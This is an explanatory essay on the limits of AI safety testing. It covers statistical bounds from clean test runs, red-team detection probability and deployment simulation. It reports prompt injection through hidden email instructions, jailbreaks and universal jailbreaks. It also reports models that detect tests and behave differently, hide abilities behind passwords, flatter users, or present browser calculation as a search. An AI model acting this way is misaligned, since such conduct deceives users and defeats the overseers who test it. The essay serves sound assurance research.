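# Why showing that an AI system can fail is easier than showing that it is safe

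## What it takes to show a failure and what it takes to rule one out

AI assurance is the practice of gathering evidence on whether an AI system is safe enough to use. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors do this mostly through tests, in which they give a system tasks or requests and record what it does. Decisions about release, purchase and regulation depend partly on the results. One harmful output proves that a system can produce harmful outputs, but even a long run of harmless ones doesn't rule out a harmful response to the next request. This is a problem for serious harms, because buyers and regulators want assurance that those harms will not happen.

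An evaluation is an organised test of a model or of a system built around one. A model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm runs the model on huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Developers combine the finished model with other software, such as a chat window, a content filter or a tool for sending mail, to make the system that people use. An evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a simulated workplace with jobs to do, or red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures.

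Suppose a firm gives its 400 employees an office assistant of this kind, which reads mail, searches shared folders and drafts replies. Some of the records it can access are confidential, such as salaries, medical notes and the papers for a planned merger. The firm requires that the assistant never disclose such a record to anyone without the right to see it. Unauthorized disclosure is therefore a failure mode, meaning a specified way a system can cause harm or break a requirement.

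### One case against all cases

A tester needs only one transcript of a leak to show that the assistant can leak. Her evidence that it never leaks would have to cover every request anyone might type, every document the assistant might open while handling it, and every user, including people who join the firm next year.

Philosophers of science described this imbalance before software testers did. Popper (1959) held in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that passing a test supports a theory only for the time being, since a later test may overthrow it. He attributed this to the logical form of universal statements, which are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". Claims that something exists have the opposite problem, since observation can prove them but not refute them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*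 gives the example of unicorns: failing to see one here does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, one demonstration would prove the claim "This model can help someone build a weapon", but no number of failed attempts would refute it.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied the point to programming in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), where he wrote that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.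 A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs, can check only a sample. Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the box. He concluded in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program.

The slogan is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, notes that when a function accepts a finite set of inputs, testing them all can prove it correct. Tests also prove correctness for the particular inputs tested. Even this may not hold for the office assistant, because current models can give different outputs for the same input. The assistant may refuse a request on Monday, then reveal the salary list in response to the same request on Tuesday.

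A single failure is also not quite as conclusive as the logic suggests. Popper granted that a defender can always call the experimental result unreliable. The firm's supplier might object that the tester had switched off a filter, or that the record was a dummy and the assistant had treated it as one. Popper answered that scientists should agree, as a rule of method, not to rescue theories in this way. The equivalent here is to define a leak before testing, and then to reproduce any leak in the configuration that staff will use. That takes perhaps a day, but a day's work can't establish that the assistant never leaks.

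### Three grades of negative claim

A negative claim is a claim that a failure mode or a dangerous ability is absent, or rarer than a stated rate. If the supplier claims in its brochure that the assistant "does not disclose confidential records", this could mean any of three things, which need very different evidence.

The claim that an AI assistant doesn't leak confidential data could mean that testers looked for leaks and found none. That is a statement about the testing, so it stays true even if the assistant leaks data later. To support it, the testers need a record of which version they used, which folders they connected, what they asked and how often. They also need some reason to think they would have noticed a leak. A tester can plant a fake salary of 61,347 and search the outputs for that figure, but this will miss a reply that gives the salary as "a little over sixty thousand".

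The supplier's claim that the system is safe could mean that it leaks on fewer than, say, one in 10,000 requests. This figure is an upper bound, a value that the true failure rate does not exceed, at a stated confidence. To support it, the supplier must test tens of thousands of requests like those staff will send and find no leaks. The bound lapses when someone changes the model or connects a new tool, because the old sample no longer represents the system in use. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one leak every working day on average if each of the 400 employees sends 25 requests a day. The bound also covers only ordinary traffic, so it does not apply to a resentful employee who rewords a request until something works.

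Or the brochure could mean that the assistant cannot leak. Sampling can't show this without trying every case, so the supplier needs an argument from how the system is built. It might put a small conventional program between the model and the files, which hands over only those records that the person asking could open herself. If that program is correct, the model never receives a record that she couldn't open. This is the kind of program Dijkstra had in mind, since engineers can specify it completely and perhaps prove it correct. But the resulting claim is narrower than the brochure's. It doesn't cover a folder with the wrong permissions, or a salary summary that the personnel manager legitimately requests and the assistant then mails to the wrong person.

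### Why AI is harder than ordinary software

Dijkstra's multiplier took a finite set of inputs, and everyone agreed on the right answer to each. The assistant takes any text in any language, plus whatever is in the documents it opens. It also doesn't reliably respond to similar inputs in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice test can shift by around 5 percentage points after changes as small as adding a space or using numbers in place of letters. Asking for the payroll file in one wording therefore shows a tester much less about the next wording than loading a bridge with ten tonnes shows an engineer about nine.

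There is also no complete specification of what the assistant should do, and a verifier can only check a system against what has been specified. Quoting a salary is clearly a leak, but it is less clear whether it is a leak to confirm that a colleague is on medical leave or to give the average pay of a team of two. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues treat the lack of a complete specification as a basic limit in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They write that even one person's fixed and well-defined preferences are hard to specify without gaps, and that some harmful tasks break down into steps that each look innocent.

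Training makes failures harder to rule out. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word or pleasing a human rater, that captures only part of what they intend. The resulting behaviour is encoded in the model's weights. When a conventional program leaks a file, a programmer can look for the faulty line and see what else depends on it. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input to a model led to a particular output. Dijkstra's advice to reason from the program text is hard to apply when that text is a trillion numbers.

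Unlike a multiplier, an AI system can have users who try to make it fail. In one large public competition, which Casper and colleagues cite, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products already in use. The office assistant is also exposed to outsiders because it is an agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. An outsider can send an email with hidden instructions that lead the assistant to search the folders and reply with the result, and no single step need look like a leak. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely target adversarial failures or failures that arise over several uses of a tool. Even without an attacker, errors become more likely as the number of steps grows. Dijkstra noted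 that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with probability of about p^N. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would therefore get all of 100 steps right about 37 per cent of the time, if the steps fail independently.

Finally, the multiplier computed the same products whether or not anyone was checking. Some current models can detect when they are being tested and act differently, so a test that finds no failures may show only how the model behaves in tests.

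Because of these difficulties, Casper and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Their example is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people. The released model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

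### How much a clean result is worth

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view about testing for dangerous abilities is *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that this attempt failed. Better instructions, more tools or further training might have brought the ability out. Bringing out a model's abilities in this way is called elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to tell when it has reached the maximum. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose ability to exploit software vulnerabilities was greatly understated by one benchmark. In that test, it exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. When another team put different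 software around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated tries.

That example shows that one early test was poor, but not that every test must be. Barnett and Thiergart concede that if the worry is human misuse, the ceiling need only cover what attackers can get out of the model. Evaluators who search better than any attacker, with longer access and versions of the model that have no safety training, could reasonably be reassured if they fail to find a dangerous ability. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and Barnett and Thiergart also judged it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 would miss important routes to harm. They make no such concession for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

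*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) focuses more on what researchers should show readers when they make a safety claim than on what tests can cover. It identifies two differences between safety research and other AI research. First, ordinary research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research must demonstrate what no one can make it do. Second, ordinary research reports average performance, but where a few rare events carry most of the harm, the average is little guide to the risk, and researchers have to bound the worst case. A study can handle one of these correctly and get the other wrong. The supplier might attack the assistant ingeniously but publish only the attacks that failed, or it might search honestly for leaks but report a mean score of 99.9 per cent, when the safety claim is about the remaining 0.1 per cent.

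Navaie concludes from this that evidence should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the failure. A claim that the assistant will not reveal the merger papers needs much more evidence than the same claim about the canteen rota. He leaves the exact amount to judgement. He cites aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable base rates, no agreed list of failure modes and no stable system to measure. He also argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs have no practical limit. He does not conclude that testing is pointless. Clinical trials also improve medicine without covering every patient.

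The usual reply is that testing is meant to provide confidence, not certainty. A University of Washington lecture slide calls Dijkstra's observation accurate "but largely immaterial" for this reason, even in safety-critical work. More precisely, a failed search counts as evidence when it had a high detection probability, which is the chance that the search would find the failure mode if it were there. The firm learns more if a paid team that broke the last two versions spends a month on this one and finds nothing than if three colleagues ask the assistant for the payroll and don't get it, which tells the firm almost nothing. Popper's view only partly supports this reply. He thought that a theory which withstands severe tests has proved its mettle, but he refused to call it even probable on that account, and a firm deciding whether to connect the merger folder wants a probability.

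If people can create a failure deliberately, they can estimate how well their search finds it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator would not trust a test just because it passed. He had known failures recreated and confirmed that the corresponding tests caught them. The study also compared the project's checks with 84 security concerns recognised independently of the project. The checks covered 69, so passing every check would have given no evidence about the other 15. The firm could test its red team in the same way by building versions of its assistant that leak in known ways and counting how many the team catches.

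However, planted failures resemble the ones somebody has thought of. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a related objection to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. In a deliberately adversarial counter-case, outside reviewers argued that black-box tests of behaviour cannot alone support a high-stakes decision to deploy. The pessimists and their critics mostly agree on the logic but disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of detecting a failure that nobody has yet seen. A tester can estimate it for a leaked salary by planting one, but it is much less clear what she would plant for an ability that a model might be concealing.

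## How low a failure rate clean tests can establish

Suppose the supplier of the office assistant runs it on 10,000 requests and finds no leak. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be one in 20,000, because an assistant with that rate would pass all 10,000 tests about 60 per cent of the time. A rate of one in 100 is very unlikely. Simple algebra can be used to work out which rates a clean run rules out.

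### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the assistant leaks on any one request, and assume that the tests are independent, so that a pass on one request does not change the chance of a pass on the next. The assistant passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 per cent upper bound. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

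p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The equation then becomes np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

After 10,000 clean tests, the assistant might still leak on 3 requests in 10,000. That would mean three leaks a day at the firm, whose 400 employees send about 10,000 requests a day, and 300 a day at a service with a million daily uses. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the supplier uses this method on many systems, the true rate will exceed the bound in at most one case in 20. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra tests, since the bound is 4.6/n at 99 per cent and 6.9/n at 99.9 per cent, but making the bound ten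 times lower takes ten times as many tests.

If one of the 10,000 requests produces a leak, the supplier rules out the values of p that would give at most one failure less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability of at most one failure is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which for small p is close to e^(−np) × (1 + np). That equals 0.05 when np is 4.74, so the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The supplier would need roughly 5,800 more tests, all clean, to bring the bound back to 3 in 10,000.

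| Upper bound (95% confidence) | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Failures the bound allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 in about three years |

Public test suites are much smaller than this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a clean run on it supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 174. By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 per cent of the time. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would pass it 12 per cent of the time.

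Kaur still sees some value in such suites, because a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would pass AdvBench cleanly only about once in 200 attempts. A clean run is therefore good evidence against a rate that high. Kaur adds that, for choosing between rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because a run with one failure also favours the lower rate. A rate of 1 per cent would produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

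### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous running for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

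In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached similar figures at NASA in 1993 by calculating how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Fault-tolerant aircraft systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies, so Butler and Finelli judged this kind of testing "clearly out of the question".

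Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence, to work out what a rational observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts in almost complete ignorance, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure. A more confident observer can start from a stronger prior, but to get even odds of surviving a million hours from a thousand-hour test, she must more or less believe before the test that the system will last that long.

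Other evidence, such as a developer's record, could in principle justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started out ignorant should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Finding and fixing bugs isn't enough either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Testers had to run one command-and-control system for 22 times its mean time to failure to reach the first reliability level in the published data, and for 70 times to reach the last. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so a supplier that fixes a leak cannot simply count its earlier clean tests as evidence for the new version.

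This argument applies only partly to language models. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 16 days. AI developers can likewise run thousands of copies of a model at once and count requests instead of hours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so the 3 billion tests needed for a bound of one failure in a billion may be no more than a day or two of traffic. But a person or program must judge all 3 billion answers, and a model that meets the bound could still fail once a day on average if it handles a billion requests a day.

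### Designing a test for absence

Testers can use the rule of three to interpret a clean run, but a developer planning an evaluation has to decide beforehand how many trials to run and how many failures to tolerate. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer picks a threshold rate, say one success in 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task, and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. The developer may reject this assumption only if a model at the threshold would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding as few times as the tested model did, or fewer. If the evaluation is too small, the developer cannot reject the assumption that the model is dangerous. Many experiments start by assuming that there is no effect, so in those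 a small sample favours whoever claims that nothing is wrong.

A test can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. The test's power is the probability that it will pass such a model, and a power curve plots that probability against the true rate. For a threshold of one in 1,000, the smallest valid test is 2,995 attempts with no successes allowed. A model that never succeeds will always pass. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the threshold rate, will pass only 74 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts will pass 22 per cent of the time. If the developer runs about 4,740 attempts and allows one success, the one-in-10,000 model will pass 92 per cent of the time.

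Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, which lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each attempt, the developer compares how well two possible success rates, such as one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, predict the results so far. With these rates, each unsuccessful attempt shifts the evidence slightly toward the lower one, and a success cancels out about 2,560 unsuccessful attempts. With 5 per cent error and 90 per cent power, the test clears the model after about 3,200 attempts without a success, compared with 4,740 for the fixed design. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40 per cent when the ability is absent. That saving is relative to a fixed test with the same guarantees, and the sequential test still needs at least as many clean attempts as the rule of three requires. If a test cleared models after only 2,000 clean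 attempts, a model at the threshold of one in 1,000 would pass 14 per cent of the time.

Developers usually test for many abilities, which raises the chance of at least one error. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 abilities and the developer tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of abilities. For 20 abilities, that leaves 0.25 per cent each and raises the zero-failure bound from 3/n to 6/n, so the developer needs twice as many tests of each ability to establish the same bound. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the strongest with 5 per cent divided by 20, the next with twice that, and so on.

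Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them, but their abstract doesn't name the evaluations. Kaur names specific suites but considers a different task, detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's rate of 1 per cent. A test with AdvBench would detect this 23 per cent of the time, and one with HarmBench, another standard suite, 19 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one, so a suite can be too small for the comparison but large enough for the bound.

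### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Direct counting records only whether each test was clean. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, instead use each request's probability of producing the unwanted output, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, it will probably pass a single test, but the elicitation probability is about 0.001. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same request or, if they care about one specific output, compute it directly from the model.

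The few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk in a large deployment. Among 1,000 test requests, the tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 per cent of all requests, and the highest marks the top 0.1 per cent. A deployment of 100,000 requests will probably include one from the top 0.001 per cent, which the test set is unlikely to contain. To estimate that request's elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues convert each test request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The method assumes that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten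 highest scores, extend it to the size of the deployment and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose the request at the top 1 per cent mark has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the one at the top 0.1 per cent mark has 10^−4. As the number of requests grows tenfold, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have an elicitation probability of about one in 60, compared with one in 10,000 for the worst in the test set.

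Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests per substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The experiments also showed that small probabilities can add up over many requests to a high combined risk, even when no single request is likely to succeed.

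The forecasts are too low a third of the time, so they aren't upper bounds, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. They tested no extrapolation beyond a thousandfold, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. A supplier could use the method to learn of a serious problem that 10,000 clean tests missed, but a reassuring forecast would be much weaker evidence.

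Later researchers have tried to make rare outputs easier to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 500,000 times less likely from the original, the estimated rate for the original is one in a million. This is the risk for one particular request, so the tester must still choose which requests to test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers a whole distribution of prompts and needs no access to the model's internals. Its method, RARETRAP, was used to estimate how often ten open-weight models and two frontier models would consume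 extreme amounts of computing resources.

### Replaying real conversations

All these estimates depend on test requests that resemble real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to get them from real use. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A second model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on live traffic to check the forecast.

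*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. The team revised its method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking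 at the results, so the forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance.

Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model takes much less computation than the simulation, and it did surprisingly well. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate, but overall their data did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better on large changes. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts got seven of the 13 right. So the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when the developer most needs a warning.

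OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a million uses a day, a failure just below that rate would happen about five times a day. The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has named in advance. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 live replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a bound of about one in 230,000, but their threshold was 0.00286 per cent, or one in 35,000. They assumed that they would notice a new behaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they accepted a 5 per cent chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviours. To meet that standard, a behaviour must be common enough to appear about 20 times in the sample on average, so the bound is 20/n instead of 3/n. This bound also assumes that the researchers never overlook a behaviour that appears ten times.

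Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools, giving it access to a copy of the original code and records of past tool responses. A model that tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. Outsiders without OpenAI's data can replay public conversations, but the estimates are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic.

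### When the bounds do not hold

The n in these formulas counts independent tests, but test suites often contain many variations on a few templates. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the supplier's 10,000 requests came from 400 templates with 25 variants each, even a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests. The bound would rise from 3 to about 10 in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and, where the clustering is large enough to matter, recommends also reporting an interval that models the dependence directly.

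Published results often make n hard to find. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers report results at or near zero. In its examples, OpenAI repeated a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini team varied the number of attempts from 5 to 30. None of these totals can be used as n without further assumptions. A "0%" reported without a total may have been rounded down from a small number of failures. For agents, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance of completing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, but warns that these bounds can change substantially under different modelling assumptions, which audits do not test.

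A clean sample also supports claims only about requests like those in the sample. If the assistant leaks only when someone writes in Portuguese and the test set is in English, even 3 million clean tests won't detect the leak. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued that conventional software's measured reliability in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this.

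Graders also miss failures. If a grader catches only a fraction s of them, clean tests bound the rate of failures it catches, and the bound on the rate of all failures rises to 3/(sn). If a search for the planted salary misses half the leaks, the bound from 10,000 clean tests doubles to 6 in 10,000. The supplier can estimate s by giving the grader known leaks, but only for the kinds of leak the supplier has thought of. Williams and colleagues' graders often need to read the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so the graders would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

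Finally, the bounds are averages over requests drawn at random, but an attacker chooses requests deliberately. Suppose one request in ten million is worded in a way that makes the assistant reveal the salary list. A run of 3 million random tests would miss it 74 per cent of the time, and the resulting bound of one in a million would be correct. But an employee who finds the wording can use it every day and share it with colleagues. The firm's safety against her depends on how hard the wording is to find, which random tests don't measure.

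## Searching for the worst case and measuring the search

A red team searches deliberately for dangerous wordings. It starts from phrasings that have broken other systems, adjusts the ones that nearly work and follows up anything odd in the replies. Suppose the firm pays such a team to attack the office assistant for two weeks, and the team never gets the salary list. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the team chose its requests deliberately, using earlier replies to guide the next ones. How much the firm has learned depends on the search's detection probability, s, which is the chance that the search would find a failure if one existed.

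The firm also has to decide how likely the failure mode seemed before the search. Call that prior chance π and set it at 10 per cent, so that 100 of every 1,000 assistants like this one would have the failure mode. If s is 90 per cent, the team exposes 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It finds nothing in the 900 sound assistants either, so 910 come through clean and 10 of those are faulty, which is about 1 per cent. If s is only 30 per cent, the team misses 70, and 70 of the 970 clean assistants are faulty, about 7 per cent. In general, the chance that remains after a clean search is

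π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

| Chance before the search | After a clean search, s = 30% | s = 60% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 1% |

Repeating a weak search helps if the repeats are independent. Each clean search multiplies the odds that the failure mode exists by 1 − s, so seven independent searches at 30 per cent lower the odds slightly more than one at 90 per cent. But if seven teams all work from the same published list of attacks, their searches amount to little more than one. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the failure, if it exists, is of a kind none of the teams would think to try, no amount of further searching by them can bring the firm's 10 per cent below about 2 per cent.

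### Estimating the detection probability

An old way to measure a search is to hide something and see whether the searchers find it. SAGE, an American air-defence system, put fake aircraft on its operators' radar screens. This kept the operators alert and showed how many of the fakes they caught. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same with software by secretly adding errors to a program and recording how fast its programmer found them. The practice became known as bebugging, or fault seeding, and Harlan Mills of IBM soon used it to estimate how many real errors remained.

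Suppose the firm plants 20 ways of leaking in test versions of its assistant, and the red team finds 16 of them along with 12 real ones. The estimate of s is 80 per cent. If the team is equally good at finding real leaks, its 12 are 80 per cent of a total of 15, so three remain. The estimate is rough with only 20 planted leaks, because a team whose true s was 60 per cent would still find 16 or more about one time in 20. Finding all 20 would show only that s was above 86 per cent. To show that s was above 99 per cent, the team would have to find all of 299 planted leaks. The algebra is the same as for clean tests, because the firm is now putting an upper bound on how often the team misses.

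Weinberg conceded that planted bugs imitate real ones less well than a dot on a screen imitates an aircraft. For AI systems, the closest equivalent is a model with an ability its makers have deliberately hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to bring out the abilities without the password. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover an ability completely, and it sometimes unlocked other abilities hidden behind different passwords. The researchers warned that the method may be unreliable where good demonstrations don't exist, for instance when the model can do something no human can demonstrate.

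Later researchers made the hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that clever prompting could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked for writing code. An evaluator who could only use prompting would therefore have had a high s for one hidden ability and an s near zero for another in the same kind of model. Researchers have also planted hidden goals in models for auditing teams to find.

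A firm can also estimate s without planting anything, by hiring two teams and comparing their finds. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose team A finds 12 leaks and team B finds 10, with six in common. Team A found six of team B's 10, so its s is about 60 per cent. Team B found six of team A's 12, so its s is about 50 per cent. If 12 leaks are 60 per cent of the total, there are about 20, and since the teams found 16 between them, about four remain. This holds only if a leak that is hard for one team is no harder than average for the other. Usually both teams find the easy leaks, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining leaks too low. The method also gives no estimate when neither team finds anything, which is when the firm would most want one.

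When a red team does succeed, the time it took indicates how strong the safeguards are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes in one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. The experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

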